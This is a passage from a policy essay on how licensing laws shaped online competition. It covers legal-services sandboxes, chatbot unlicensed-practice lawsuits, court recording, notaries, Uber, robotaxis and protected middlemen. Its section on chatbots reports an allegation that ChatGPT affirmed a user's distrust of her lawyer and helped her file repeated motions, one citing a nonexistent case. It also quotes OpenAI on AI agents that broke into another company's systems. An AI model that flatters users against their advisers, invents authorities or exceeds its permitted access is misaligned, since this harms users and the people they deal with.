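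Participants delivered tens of thousands of services in the first few years, with well under one complaint of harm per thousand. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* defines three kinds of harm: a wrong legal result, an unnecessary service, and a failure to use one's rights because of bad advice. The low complaint rate is only partly reassuring, because customers who suffer the third kind may never learn of it and so will not complain. An audit of the advice by independent lawyers would catch more of the harm.

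The most detailed evaluation of Utah's sandbox comes from IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver. The evaluation is favourable, but Utah based the sandbox largely on a model that IAALS published in 2019. Most entrants used the sandbox to bring in outside money or new kinds of staff while lawyers kept doing the legal work. Entrants made much less use of software that advises clients by itself, even where the court was willing to allow it.

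Arizona abolished its ban on outside ownership of law firms from 2021. By 2025 it had licensed more than 100 firms with outside owners, including the accountancy group KPMG's law firm, and many of the rest handle personal injury claims. Every such firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, and licensed people still give the advice. Owners can therefore automate as much of the preparation as they like, but they cannot sell a chatbot's advice as the firm's own unless a lawyer takes responsibility for it. In 2025 California passed a law that restricts its lawyers from sharing fees with such firms in other states.

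England's Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only six activities, including conducting a lawsuit and speaking in the higher courts. General legal advice is not among them, so a tenant may get advice about a lease from anyone or from a chatbot. The Act also let non-lawyers own law firms.

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates most English law firms, authorised Garfield AI, the first firm to deliver its services through an AI system. Garfield helps small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. It charges £2 for a polite reminder letter and £50 for the claim form, and it can take a case as far as the hearing. The firm needed authorisation because running a lawsuit is a reserved activity. The regulator requires the client to approve each step, bars the system from suggesting case law because language models invent cases, and holds named solicitors accountable for everything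 the system sends. At first one of the founders, a solicitor, checked every document, and the firm planned to check only samples later, the same sequence as in Utah's plan for prescription renewals.

### Chatbots that answer anyone

General chatbots were not designed as legal services, but they draft motions for anyone who asks. Kalish cites two studies that found writing flagged as AI-generated in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has grown every year since ChatGPT's release. AI detectors make mistakes, so the exact figure is uncertain. The rise suggests the ban has done little to slow this use, since litigants break no rule by writing their own papers with a chatbot's help.

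The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that the chatbot's maker practiced law without a license. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that the settlement ruled out reopening the case. According to Nippon, she gave ChatGPT his messages and asked whether he was "gaslighting" her, it answered yes, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case. According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, she went on to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices in that case, and then a new lawsuit. One filing cited a case that does not exist.

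Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abusing the court process. It wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that OpenAI stop practising law in Illinois, National Law Review reports. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, and that a program which predicts text cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other claims require. Nippon replies that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool. It has also quoted OpenAI, which described AI agents that broke into another company's systems as "hyperfocused" on their goal.

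The licensing claim may depend on whether a chatbot is a "person". According to Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, Nippon relied on the older Illinois statute, which forbids any unlicensed "person" to practise law. Kalish thinks the 1917 ban on corporations practising law would fit better, but Nippon did not use it. If OpenAI wins because a chatbot is not a person, another plaintiff could sue under the corporate statute.

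Nippon, an insurer, was also never the chatbot's client. Illinois adopted its ban on unlicensed law practice to protect clients from bad advice, but Nippon is using it to try to recover the cost of facing an opponent who had help. Kalish argues that an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would plainly have broken the law. The case was still pending in October 2026.

An earlier target was DoNotPay, a website that began with parking tickets and called itself "the world's first robot lawyer". A customer's class action in 2023 accused it of practising law in California without a licence, according to Akin Gump's *Class Action Complaint Against DoNotPay Inc. in San Francisco Superior Court* (2023). The lasting sanction, however, came from the Federal Trade Commission, which objected that the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a lawyer's. DoNotPay paid $193,000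 and agreed to stop making such claims without evidence. The Commission was applying ordinary advertising law, which covers businesses whether or not their trade needs a licence.

A New York bill, S7263, would let users sue for damages when a chatbot gives responses that would count as unlicensed practice if a person gave them. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, presents it as a ban on impersonation. She argues that a person who poses as a doctor and makes somebody ill commits a crime, and that the same standard should apply to a chatbot. Critics say the bill goes much further. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Law commentary, argues that it leaves courts to guess where information ends and practice begins.

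Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* notes that under the New York bill a company could not escape liability by warning users that the chatbot isn't human. In Texas, a warning is what makes legal software lawful. A chatbot company might therefore offer answers in Texas that it withholds in New York. The New York bill has been with the Senate's rules committee since 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and lapses at the end of the year unless it passes. Bills elsewhere are milder, and a tracker by Gluck and Fryc has a category for those that only require a disclaimer when a chatbot gives legal, financial or medical advice.

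Bar guidance in 2025 and 2026 has been of limited help to chatbot makers, because most of it covers lawyers' own use of AI. In Florida, anyone can ask the bar's committee whether a planned service would count as unlicensed practice of law. A company that asks risks being officially told that it would, which may be one reason to launch first.

### Court reporters

A California statute bars courts from using electronic recording to make the official record in most cases, even when no court reporter is available. A person who loses a case needs that record to appeal, because the higher court presumes the judge was right unless the person can use the record to prove otherwise.

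California doesn't have enough court reporters. In *Family Violence Appellate Project v. Superior Court*, a state supreme court ruling, Guerrero (2026) reports that Los Angeles held more than 332,000 hearings without a word-for-word record in 2023. Across the state there were over a million in the year to March 2024, more than 70% of all hearings in the larger civil cases, family cases and probate. The rich could hire a private reporter, but one of the charities that brought the case had turned away dozens of abuse survivors who wanted to appeal, because there was no record of their trials.

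The statute does allow recording in minor criminal cases and smaller civil ones, and California's courts often use it there. Most courtrooms in the four counties concerned already had the equipment. Federal courts record hearings too. The same courts could therefore use the same microphones to record a small debt claim but not a custody hearing. Distrust of the technology can't explain that difference, and the comparison is cleaner than any in the lawyers' cases.

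Reporters' unions and associations disputed that the shortage was beyond the courts' control and blamed it on poor hiring. They expected the number of reporters to grow now that California accepts licences from some other states and certifies "voice writers", who need much less training. They also argued that recordings miss speakers and contain unintelligible stretches.

The court ruled unanimously against them on 10 August 2026. It did not decide which method is more accurate, because a recording is better than no record. Courts must now record a hearing if a litigant asks for a record, cannot afford a private reporter and would otherwise go without. The ban on recording still applies where a reporter is available. The court relied on its inherent power to help poor litigants, not on the constitution, though At the Lectern, in *Supreme Court creates exception to statute prohibiting most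 electronic recording* (2026), saw a pointed warning to the legislature not to undo the result. Dangelantonio (2026) reported in *LA County courts are making it easier to request recordings of some hearings* that Los Angeles was taking requests for recordings by November.

The ruling concerned audio recording, which is decades old. Speech-recognition software needs a recording or a live microphone, so the statute also kept AI transcription out of the official record without mentioning AI.

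### Notaries

A notary checks a signer's identity, watches them sign and adds a seal. State laws traditionally required the signer to be in the same room. In 2012, Virginia became the first state to let notaries do this by video, and more than 20 states had passed similar laws by early 2020. When offices closed that spring, governors in most of the remaining states issued emergency orders allowing it.

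Many of these orders became permanent laws, while the telehealth waivers mostly lapsed. Well over 40 states now have such a law. New York's took effect in 2023. California passed its law that year, but its notaries may have to wait until 2030 for the state to build the system. Notaries had little reason to resist, because their commission is cheap and easy to get, and video lets them serve customers across the country from home.

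The new laws let people sign before a notary by video instead of in person. Software now compares the signer's face with an identity document and asks about their past addresses, but a notary must still watch on screen and apply the seal. The remaining restrictions often involve lawyers' work. Connecticut's 2023 law excludes wills and real-estate closings, the meetings at which a house changes hands. Georgia, which requires a lawyer to conduct closings, let its emergency order on remote notarization lapse and had passed no permanent law by 2025.

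## Taxis and driverless cars: when technology goes round the licence

Notaries mostly waited for new laws before working by video, but Uber and Lyft didn't, and taxis became the standard example of a trade whose legal protection failed against the internet. Driverless cars now threaten the same trade, but the rules they face are much harder to get round.

### A cap on cabs

Since 1937 New York has limited the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to carry a medallion, a metal plate on the bonnet. By 2014 there were about 13,600 medallions. An owner can drive the cab, lease it to other drivers or sell the medallion. The medallion gives its owner the right to pick up people who hail a cab in the street. According to *Rise, Fall, and Implications of the NYC Medallion Market*, yellow cabs may do this anywhere in the city and green cabs only in certain areas. All other hire cars may take only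 passengers who have booked.

The price of a medallion is a rough measure of what this protection is worth. If investors want a 5% return, a $1 million medallion has to earn about $50,000 a year after costs, and it can do that only while the city refuses to issue many more. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes a driver who bought one with a partner for $910,013 and expected it to pay for his retirement. Prices peaked at up to $1.3 million in 2013 (Washington Square News, *Trouble for taxis in a struggling industry*, 2025). By October 2025 a medallion cost about $115,000, up from $90,000 a year earlier (AutoMarketplace, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, 2025).

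Uber was not the only cause of the collapse in medallion prices. The NYU Marron Institute mentions press reports of misconduct by people who sold medallions and lent against them, so a credit bubble probably accounted for part of the peak price. Many drivers who had borrowed to buy medallions were ruined.

### Growing before the regulators acted

Uber got around New York's cap on yellow cabs by using the category of booked cars, which the city licensed but did not limit in number. In law, a passenger who taps a phone and gets into a car two minutes later has booked a ride, even though it feels like hailing a cab. Yellow cabs kept their exclusive right to street hails, but fewer people needed to hail.

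From 2012, Lyft and Uber went further in other cities and let people without a taxi licence carry passengers in their own cars. The companies argued that they were technology platforms introducing riders to drivers, so taxi law did not apply to them. California's regulator first ordered them to stop, then in 2013 created a new legal category for them, the "transportation network company", with its own rules on insurance and background checks. Most states had passed similar laws by the end of 2017.

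Weak enforcement gave the companies time to grow. City inspectors had to catch drivers one at a time, and Uber often paid the fines. In some cities its software also identified suspected inspectors and showed them cars that did not exist. By early 2015 New York had more Uber cars than yellow cabs.

By then many voters used Uber and stood to lose from limits on it. When New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the company's growth that summer, Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed riders the long waits it said his plan would cause. He dropped the plan within days.

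The public did not always side with the companies. Austin voted in 2016 to keep fingerprint checks for drivers, and Uber and Lyft left the city. They returned a year later, after the Texas legislature overrode local rules. *Uber State Interference* (2018), from the workers' rights advocacy group NELP, argues that such state laws pushed costs onto drivers and reduced access for disabled passengers.

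Early enforcement could also keep ride-hailing companies out. Lyft launched in Buffalo, New York, in 2014 but withdrew within months after the state challenged its insurance. Ride-hailing returned there only after the legislature passed a statewide law in 2017. That law put the companies under the state's motor-vehicle department and let larger counties and cities opt out of the state system, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Albany's Three Men in a Room Squash Transparency Measures* (2017).

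New York City eventually restored some protection by pausing most new licences for booked cars in 2018 and setting minimum pay for app drivers the next year. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission was still reporting on the pause in early 2026 (*License Pause Report*, 2026). The pause now protects Uber drivers as well as cab owners.

### Did the licence make rides better?

If licensed drivers are safer, bypassing the licence made passengers worse off. Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) tested this with Uber's trip records in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper published in August. They measured quality by passengers' star ratings and safety by driving data, such as how often drivers braked hard.

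The design relies on how Uber assigns trips. The app generally sends the nearest driver, whether or not that driver has a licence, so which kind of driver a passenger gets is close to chance. The paper compares the two kinds of driver in two places:

- **New Jersey.** Uber drivers from New York City and from New Jersey could both pick up passengers there, but only the New Yorkers needed a city licence. It took several courses and a fingerprint check, and cost at least $2,000.
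- **Houston.** The city had required a licence and fingerprint check until the 2017 state law abolished the requirement, which let in drivers who had never had one.

Hall and colleagues found no consistent evidence that licensing improved rides in either place. In Houston the new drivers matched the previously licensed ones on ratings and driving, even though the two groups differed a lot in age and experience.

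Hicks's 2022 dissertation, an earlier version of the research, found inconsistent results. In New Jersey, licensed drivers got lower ratings but braked hard less often, while in Houston they got higher ratings and braked hard more often. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Essays on historical and contemporary occupational licensing in the United States*, a review of the dissertation, rated its causal evidence as low because other differences between the drivers could explain the results. The 2026 paper adds further statistical checks, but the same concern applies to some extent.

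The study also covers less than its title suggests. Uber screened all its drivers and could drop those with poor ratings, so the study compares a licence plus Uber's checks with Uber's checks alone. Star ratings and braking data would miss rare events such as assaults, which fingerprint checks are meant to prevent. Hall worked for Uber when he and his colleagues wrote an early draft, though according to that draft Hicks and Kleiner were not under contract with the company.

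### Korea ends Tada

South Korea's taxi drivers beat Tada, a popular app, after it had launched. Tada started in Seoul in 2018 and sent passengers an 11-seat van with a driver. Korean law generally barred rental companies from supplying drivers, but made an exception for vans of 11 to 15 seats, intended for group tourism. Tada used that exception to run what was in effect a taxi service, and soon had about 1,500 vans and more than a million registered users.

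Taxi drivers, many of whom had paid heavily for their permits, held mass protests. Prosecutors charged Tada's executives with running an illegal taxi business, but a Seoul court acquitted them in February 2020. About two weeks later the National Assembly narrowed the exception to allow vans with drivers only for tourism, and only if the customer hired the van for at least six hours or started or ended the trip at an airport or port. Tada shut down its main service that April.

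Tada had the visible benefit and fast growth that helped Uber, and it had won in court. But the vote came weeks before a general election, and Korea's roughly 250,000 taxi drivers were spread across the country, while Tada's customers were mostly around Seoul. A company that launches first can build support before lawmakers act, but lawmakers may still side with the incumbents. Koreans kept using apps to call cars, mainly Kakao's, which sends licensed taxis.

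### Driverless cars have to ask first

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets, with staff at the wheel, and argued that it did not need the state's testing permit. Within a week, California revoked the registration of all 16 cars, and Uber moved them to Arizona. The same approach had worked against taxi regulators across the country, but the motor-vehicle department could stop Uber because there were only 16 cars and it could make each of them illegal to drive.

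Regulators can easily enforce a requirement for approval before launch against a robotaxi company, because it owns a small, conspicuous fleet and has a great deal to lose. Ride-hailing companies were harder to police because their rule-breaking was spread over thousands of private cars that looked like any others.

Regulatory delay helps a company that can launch without approval, because it gains customers while the regulator decides. A company that needs approval first is kept out of the market by the delay, and it has no local customers to complain.

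Some states give that approval through one statewide system that cities cannot override, while in others existing law effectively requires a human driver and the legislature has not changed it. The table shows the position in late 2026.

| Place | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | State authorisation; cities may not add their own rules | Driverless rides on sale in Austin and other cities |
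| California | State permits to run driverless cars and to charge passengers; no city veto | Rides on sale around San Francisco and Los Angeles, without freeways since November |
| New York | One hand on the wheel, with exemptions only for testing | No driverless service |
| Massachusetts | No law allowing commercial service | Testing in Boston with humans at the wheel |
| Washington, D.C. | Testing only, with an operator aboard | Bill for a commercial permit under debate |
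| Illinois | No law allowing commercial service | Pilot bill stalled; Waymo mapping Chicago |

Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest American robotaxi operator, was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten cities by June (Popa, 2026, *New York City has defeated Waymo*). By November it was in 15 metropolitan areas. WGY reported in February that Waymo aimed to reach a million weekly rides by the end of the year (*Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget*, 2026).

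### How opponents kept robotaxis out

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxi pilots in the state, but not in New York City. Companies would have had to pay $1 million, show $5 million in financial security and find a locality that wanted them. Taxi drivers, unions and some legislators objected, and she withdrew the plan a month later. Jefferson (2026) reports in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* that the opponents included safety advocates and a drivers' group backed by Uber. Waymo's permit to test in New York City with a human driver has since expired. Waymo now funds a campaign group of former officials to make its case.

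The law that keeps Waymo out of New York requires every motorist, not only taxi drivers, to keep a hand on the wheel. Unlike Korea's taxi drivers, who had to win a new protection, the incumbents only had to stop the legislature from changing an existing law.

Their case rests on both jobs and safety, but the safety argument has become harder to make in general terms. In July 2026 researchers at Hunter College in New York reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire cars, then retracted the report after Waymo pointed out errors. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes than for-hire cars (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*). Yet federal officials are investigating a Waymo that hit a child near a school, and the company has admitted that its cars repeatedly failed to stop for school buses in Austin.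 Some disability advocates support robotaxis because human drivers sometimes refuse blind passengers with guide dogs.

The Massachusetts governor's office planned to include permission for driverless services in an economic development bill, but dropped it in the spring of 2026 after meeting labour leaders (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*). The groups it met included the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 drivers. Twelve years earlier, Boston's taxi drivers had protested against Uber. Boston councillors have also proposed an ordinance that would ban robotaxis until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in the car (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo*).

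In Washington, DC, inaction was enough to stall driverless cars. Masley, who wants the service allowed, explains in *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?* that the city's transport department has never opened applications for driverless testing, though the law provides for a permit. The department had also still not delivered a report due in October 2022, and the council committee's chairman refused to move an earlier bill without it.

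The current bill, which had a hearing in July 2026, would create a commercial permit. Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the cost at $6 million for three years, compared with $5,500 in application fees for a ride-hailing company with human drivers. Waymo could afford the permit, but a start-up might not be able to, so the requirement could protect Waymo from later rivals.

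CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance* reports that the council passed a rule requiring a human monitor in driverless vehicles, but the mayor vetoed it and an attempt to override the veto failed 7–5 in October. A monitor would cost the company about as much as a driver, which would remove most of the reason to run a robotaxi.

### California narrows a permit

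On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the problem had recurred despite earlier fixes (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It also stopped using freeways in its other markets, which the order did not cover. This was the second such halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

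This may be a pause rather than a stall, since Waymo is working with the state to resume. Either way, protection for taxi drivers doesn't explain it. California had already let Waymo compete with taxis across two of its largest urban areas, and withdrew one part of that permission because of specific driving errors. A forecaster who looked only at the strength of the taxi lobby would have expected no trouble in California.

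### Which rules a company can outrun

To predict where AI will stall, a forecaster therefore needs to know whether the law can stop a service before it has any customers. Car dealers' laws and the required signature on a prescription can. Bans on unlicensed advice are usually enforced only after a regulator or an injured customer complains, and by then millions of people may already be asking a chatbot for advice.

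Prior approval also has a weakness as a predictor, because one vote can remove it. In the same month, robotaxi rides were on sale in Austin and illegal in Buffalo, although neither city had many taxi drivers by national standards. The Texas legislature had allowed robotaxis and New York's had not, though New York's law came close to changing in January 2026.

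## Did the law do it? Protected and unprotected middlemen compared

New York's taxi owners lost most of their wealth while the law still capped their number, and car dealers kept their role under laws that hardly changed. A single trade can therefore be used to argue that the law decided everything or nothing. Comparing many trades, including some that the law barely protected, gives a better idea of how much the law mattered.

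In January 2001 Robert Atkinson of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank linked to centrist Democrats, published *The Revenge of the Disintermediated*. He argued that middlemen threatened by the web were turning to legislatures, regulators and collusion instead of competing on price and service. *Testimony of Robert Atkinson* (2002) lists these middlemen as wine and beer wholesalers, car dealers, music shops, travel agents, pharmacies, mortgage brokers, real-estate agents, auctioneers, lawyers, radiologists and college professors.

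The list is a fair test because he wrote it before anyone knew who would survive. Most music shops have closed. Travel agents asked Congress and the administration to shut down Orbitz, a booking site that airlines owned, and failed. Car dealers, wine wholesalers and pharmacies had statutes protecting them and are still in business. But so are professors and real-estate agents, and many of the survivors might have withstood the web without legal protection.

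### Where the $15 billion came from

Atkinson estimated that this protectionism cost American consumers at least $15 billion a year. He called the figure preliminary and conservative at a September 2002 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *State Impediments to E-Commerce* (2002). Neither his testimony nor the index of state laws he published the same year breaks the total down by industry or separates the cost of laws from the cost of private pressure.

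A calculation by Robert Gertner, an economist at the University of Chicago, is easier to check. He presented it at the Federal Trade Commission's October 2002 workshop on barriers to online trade, transcribed in *Possible Anticompetitive Efforts to Restrict Competition on the Internet* (2002). Americans spent over $700 billion a year on existing homes and about $200 billion on cars. If the web took one percentage point off agents' commissions and 2% off the price of cars, buyers and sellers would save about $7 billion a year on homes and $4 billion on cars.

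Almost two-thirds of that saving, $7 billion, comes from homes, which owners could already sell without an agent. Commissions have barely moved since, even after the 2024 settlement. Repealing every protective statute in 2002 might therefore have saved the other $4 billion but little of the $7 billion on homes.

NetChoice, a trade group, soon produced a higher estimate of $32 billion from just four markets: cars, homes, contact lenses and airline tickets. InternetNews' *A Little Lobbying Music, Please* noted that NetChoice's members included eBay, Orbitz, eRealty and 1-800 Contacts, which probably explained the choice of markets. The law did little to protect travel agents, so the barrier in at least one of the four markets wasn't mainly legal.

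Private pressure was an obstacle at the time. In a Forrester Research survey of 50 manufacturers, two-thirds said conflict with shops was their biggest problem in selling online. Levi Strauss closed its online shop in 1999, mainly because retailers objected, according to Reason's *Consumers, Wake Up! Middlemen Are Ripping You Off*. Levi's now sells jeans on its own website, as most clothing brands do.

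Car dealers tried the same tactic. In the late 1990s, 25 Chrysler dealers in the Northwest threatened to refuse certain models unless Chrysler sent fewer cars to a dealer that sold online. The FTC charged them with an illegal boycott, and they settled. State legislatures could lawfully give dealers much the same protection, and those statutes have lasted for decades. The comparison is good evidence for the first premise because the trade and product were the same and only the legal backing differed.

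### Ten industries, 24 years later

The FTC held its workshop, which covered ten industries, to hear from both sides. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, said the agency was "in a learning mode" and had not decided which restrictions harmed consumers.

| Industry | Protection alleged in 2002 | Online sale in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Retailing | Pressure from shops on manufacturers, without a law | Open; about a sixth of US retail sales |
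| Cars | Franchise laws in every state | Mostly closed to makers with dealers; partly open to those without |
| Wine | Bans on shipping to homes | Wineries may ship to nearly every state, out-of-state shops to far fewer |
| Contact lenses | Seller licences; prescribers who kept the prescription | Open nationwide to buyers with a prescription |
| Real estate and finance | Local offices for mortgage brokers; lawyers-only closings | Mortgages and shares open; agents still handle most home sales |
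| Caskets | Sales reserved for funeral directors | Open in most states, though most families buy from the funeral home |
| Health care and online pharmacy | State licences; limits on electronic prescriptions | Open to sellers and doctors with the right state licences |
| Online charter schools | School districts that would not pay | Open in many states |
| Auctions | Auctioneers' licences | Open |
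| Legal services | Ban on unlicensed practice | Documents open; personal advice mostly reserved for lawyers |

Of the ten industries, only car sales remain largely closed. In most of the others, the law either changed or left room for a different kind of online business. The ten are not a random sample, though, because the FTC picked industries where somebody had complained.

In *The Best States for E-Commerce*, published before the workshop, Atkinson and Wilhelm (2002) scored every state from 0 to 10 on eight kinds of protective law, along with its internet taxes and online government services. For example, 17 states required mortgage brokers to keep a local office, and 15 in effect barred online lens sellers. Oregon ranked friendliest to internet users and South Carolina least friendly.

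Atkinson and Wilhelm admitted that the scoring was subjective, and they did not check whether people in low-scoring states bought less online. The car scores are also out of date. Hawaii and Mississippi shared the top score of 8, and Illinois got 0. But Illinois now lets electric-car makers without dealers, such as Tesla and Rivian, sell directly to buyers, and Mississippi tightened its law in 2023.

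**Caskets.** Oklahoma allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. A license required two years of college, a one-year apprenticeship and embalming 25 bodies, none of which helps much with online sales. Kim Powers, who sold caskets online, sued. The Federal Trade Commission filed a brief in her case explaining that federal funeral rules aimed to open casket sales to competition (FTC testimony to Congress, 2002).

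Powers lost in 2004. The appeals court said that handing out economic favours was "the favored pastime of state and local governments" and that the Constitution did not forbid it. Other appeals courts struck down similar laws in Tennessee in 2002 and Louisiana in 2013. Even in Oklahoma, the board applied its rule only to sales within the state, so an out-of-state seller could ship a casket to an Oklahoman.

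In *State Casket Sales Restrictions*, Chevalier and Scott Morton (2008) compared states that restrict casket sales with states that don't. Funeral homes in the restricted states earned more from caskets but less from their other services. The laws kept casket websites out of the market, but the total cost of a funeral was about the same in both groups. Families buy a funeral as a package, usually within days of a death, so a home that loses casket sales can charge more for the rest.

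North Carolina required auctioneers to take an 80-hour course, including 16 hours on bid calling, voice control and breathing. The state's licensing board wanted people who sold other people's goods on eBay to get the same licence or face a $2,000 fine, but it held off because of bad publicity. Illinois passed a licensing law, then replaced the licence with simple registration after talks with eBay. EBay argued that it provided a venue and never took possession of the goods. It also had over 50 million users worldwide, and few legislators would have wanted to tell voters that they needed auctioneer training to sell their belongings online.

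Online charter schools are publicly funded schools that teach children at home. The middleman is the local school district, which in Pennsylvania had to pay for any resident who enrolled. Many districts refused, and their association sued. A 2002 state law settled the dispute by making the state education department responsible for approving the schools, which now teach about 60,000 children.

The districts had a point about quality. CREDO, a Stanford research centre, compared online charter pupils with similar pupils in ordinary public schools in its *Online Charter School Study* (2015). Each year, the online pupils fell behind in maths by the equivalent of 180 days of teaching, about a whole school year. Removing a barrier to online competition seems to have left many of these children worse off, though pupils who switch to online schools may already be struggling in ways the comparison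 missed.

### Travel agents, stockbrokers and tax preparers

Most states did not require travel agents to have a licence, and no law made airlines use them. Until 1995 airlines typically paid agents 10% of the fare. They then cut the rate in steps, and by 2002 the big American airlines paid no standard commission on domestic tickets. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 travel agents in 2000 and roughly 70,000 a decade later. The attacks of September 2001 and two recessions account for some of the fall. Many of the remaining agents sell cruises and complicated trips, for which the supplier still pays them or the customer pays a fee.

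Stockbrokers must register and pass exams, but these requirements did not block online trading. Any firm could become a broker by meeting the same conditions, and no licensed person had to approve each trade. Brokers must judge whether an investment suits a customer only if they recommend it, so software could carry out a customer's own order from start to finish.

Brokers once had much stronger protection. The New York Stock Exchange fixed minimum commissions until regulators abolished them on 1 May 1975, which let discount brokers enter the market two decades before online trading. The discounter Charles Schwab charged $29.95 for an online trade in 1998 and nothing from October 2019. Brokers now earn money in other ways, such as interest on customers' cash. Although the web made trades nearly free, America has more people selling securities and financial services than in 2000, because many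 moved from taking orders to giving advice for a yearly fee.

Tax preparation is the hardest case for the view that middlemen survive because the law protects them. In most states, anyone with an identification number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may prepare federal returns for money. The IRS tried to require a test and yearly training, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the agency had no authority to do so. Cheap software has been on sale since the 1980s, and more than nine in ten individual returns now reach the IRS electronically.

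Yet paid preparers still file slightly more than half of those electronic returns, and their share was also around half before the web. Software replaced doing returns by hand more than it replaced preparers. Every year, people pay for help with a task they could legally do themselves, often for much less.

The few states that regulate preparers also allow a comparison of the quality of returns. The US Government Accountability Office (2008), in *Tax Preparers*, found that paid preparers' returns were more likely to be accurate in Oregon, which tests preparers, than in the rest of the country, and less likely to be accurate in California, which requires training but no test. Neither result proves that the rules were the cause, but supporters of licensing can cite Oregon's as evidence.

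The tax software firms have also had some protection. In 2002 the IRS agreed not to build a free filing service if the firms offered one to people on lower incomes. The IRS dropped that promise in 2019, launched its own service in 2024, and closed it before the 2026 filing season.

### Other reasons middlemen survive

People buy flights often and can compare them by price and time, but selling a house is rare and involves a lot of money. This helps explain why most home sellers in Madison kept their agents. It doesn't explain the cases of tax returns, which people file every year, or contact lenses, which they reorder several times a year.

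*Trust.* A customer may want somebody to answer for the result. Astashkina, Bray and colleagues studied a Moscow app that matches housekeepers with clients. Once a client had found a good cleaner, the two could have arranged later visits privately and avoided the app's fee. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Wants to Ditch the Middleman. Or Do They?* (2024) reports that location data showed no sign of this. The study covers one app in one city, but it shows that customers may stay with a middleman they could easily avoid.

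MIT Sloan Management Review's *The New E-Commerce Intermediaries* lists nine ways middlemen add value and argues that they will have to provide three of them, all involving information, for free. Travel agents offered mostly information on simple flights, so they had little left to charge for. Funeral directors and optometrists also provide a service in person and can bundle the product with it.

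Control of data explains the difference between travel agents and real-estate agents at least as well as the licence does. Airlines decided who could see their seats and fares, and they wanted to sell direct, whereas home listings sat in databases that the middlemen ran. The number of sellers also matters, because a few large airlines could cut agents' pay on their own, while millions of home sellers would each have had to negotiate.

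New middlemen have also replaced old ones. Kathryn Judge, a law professor, argues in an essay on History News Network that the web turned Amazon from a bookshop into "a middleman among middlemen", which charges smaller sellers for access to customers. A fall in the number of shops therefore overstates how much producers now sell directly to customers.

These explanations are weakest for simple, standard products, where the gap between protected and unprotected middlemen is wide. Atkinson told Congress that Americans bought 15% of their airline tickets online in 2002. Online and mail-order sellers of contact lenses did not reach a similar share until about 2014, although lenses are just as standard and easier to reorder. The German pharmacies described earlier give a closer comparison because the same websites sold both prescription and non-prescription medicines. They did far better with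 the non-prescription ones, though urgency and fixed prices explain part of the difference.

### What licences do on a platform

In home repair, researchers can separate the effect of licensing from most of these other causes, because some states license a trade and their neighbours don't. Blair and Fisher (2022), in *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?*, used records from an online service that passes homeowners' requests to tradespeople, and compared requests for the same kind of work on either side of state borders. Where the state required a licence, a request was about 25% less likely to be accepted by any tradesperson. This was because fewer tradespeople were available, and there was no sign that licences attracted more customers.

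That effect is large, but it was measured in matches on one platform. A homeowner whose request failed may have phoned a plumber instead. Fisher was also chief economist at Angi, a company that runs such platforms and gains from having more tradespeople on them.

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, tested whether customers care about licences. On another large home-services platform, professionals could upload proof of a licence, and a badge appeared on their profile once the platform had checked it. The time this took varied for reasons unrelated to the professional's quality, so the researchers could compare the same person's chances of being hired before and after the badge appeared. The badge had no detectable effect on those chances, while prices and review scores mattered a great deal.

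The researchers also surveyed more than 5,000 people who had recently hired someone to work on their home. Fewer than 1% gave the licence as one of their main reasons for their choice. In states and trades with stricter rules, customers got fewer offers and paid more, but were no more satisfied and no more likely to use the platform again.

Customers seem to get from reviews much of the reassurance that licences used to provide, at least for home repairs. This weakens the argument that protected trades survive online because customers want a licensed person. One gap in the evidence is that customers can rate a painter's work at once but may not discover bad wiring for years. Some customers may also ignore licence badges because they assume everyone on the site is licensed.

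### How far the first premise survives

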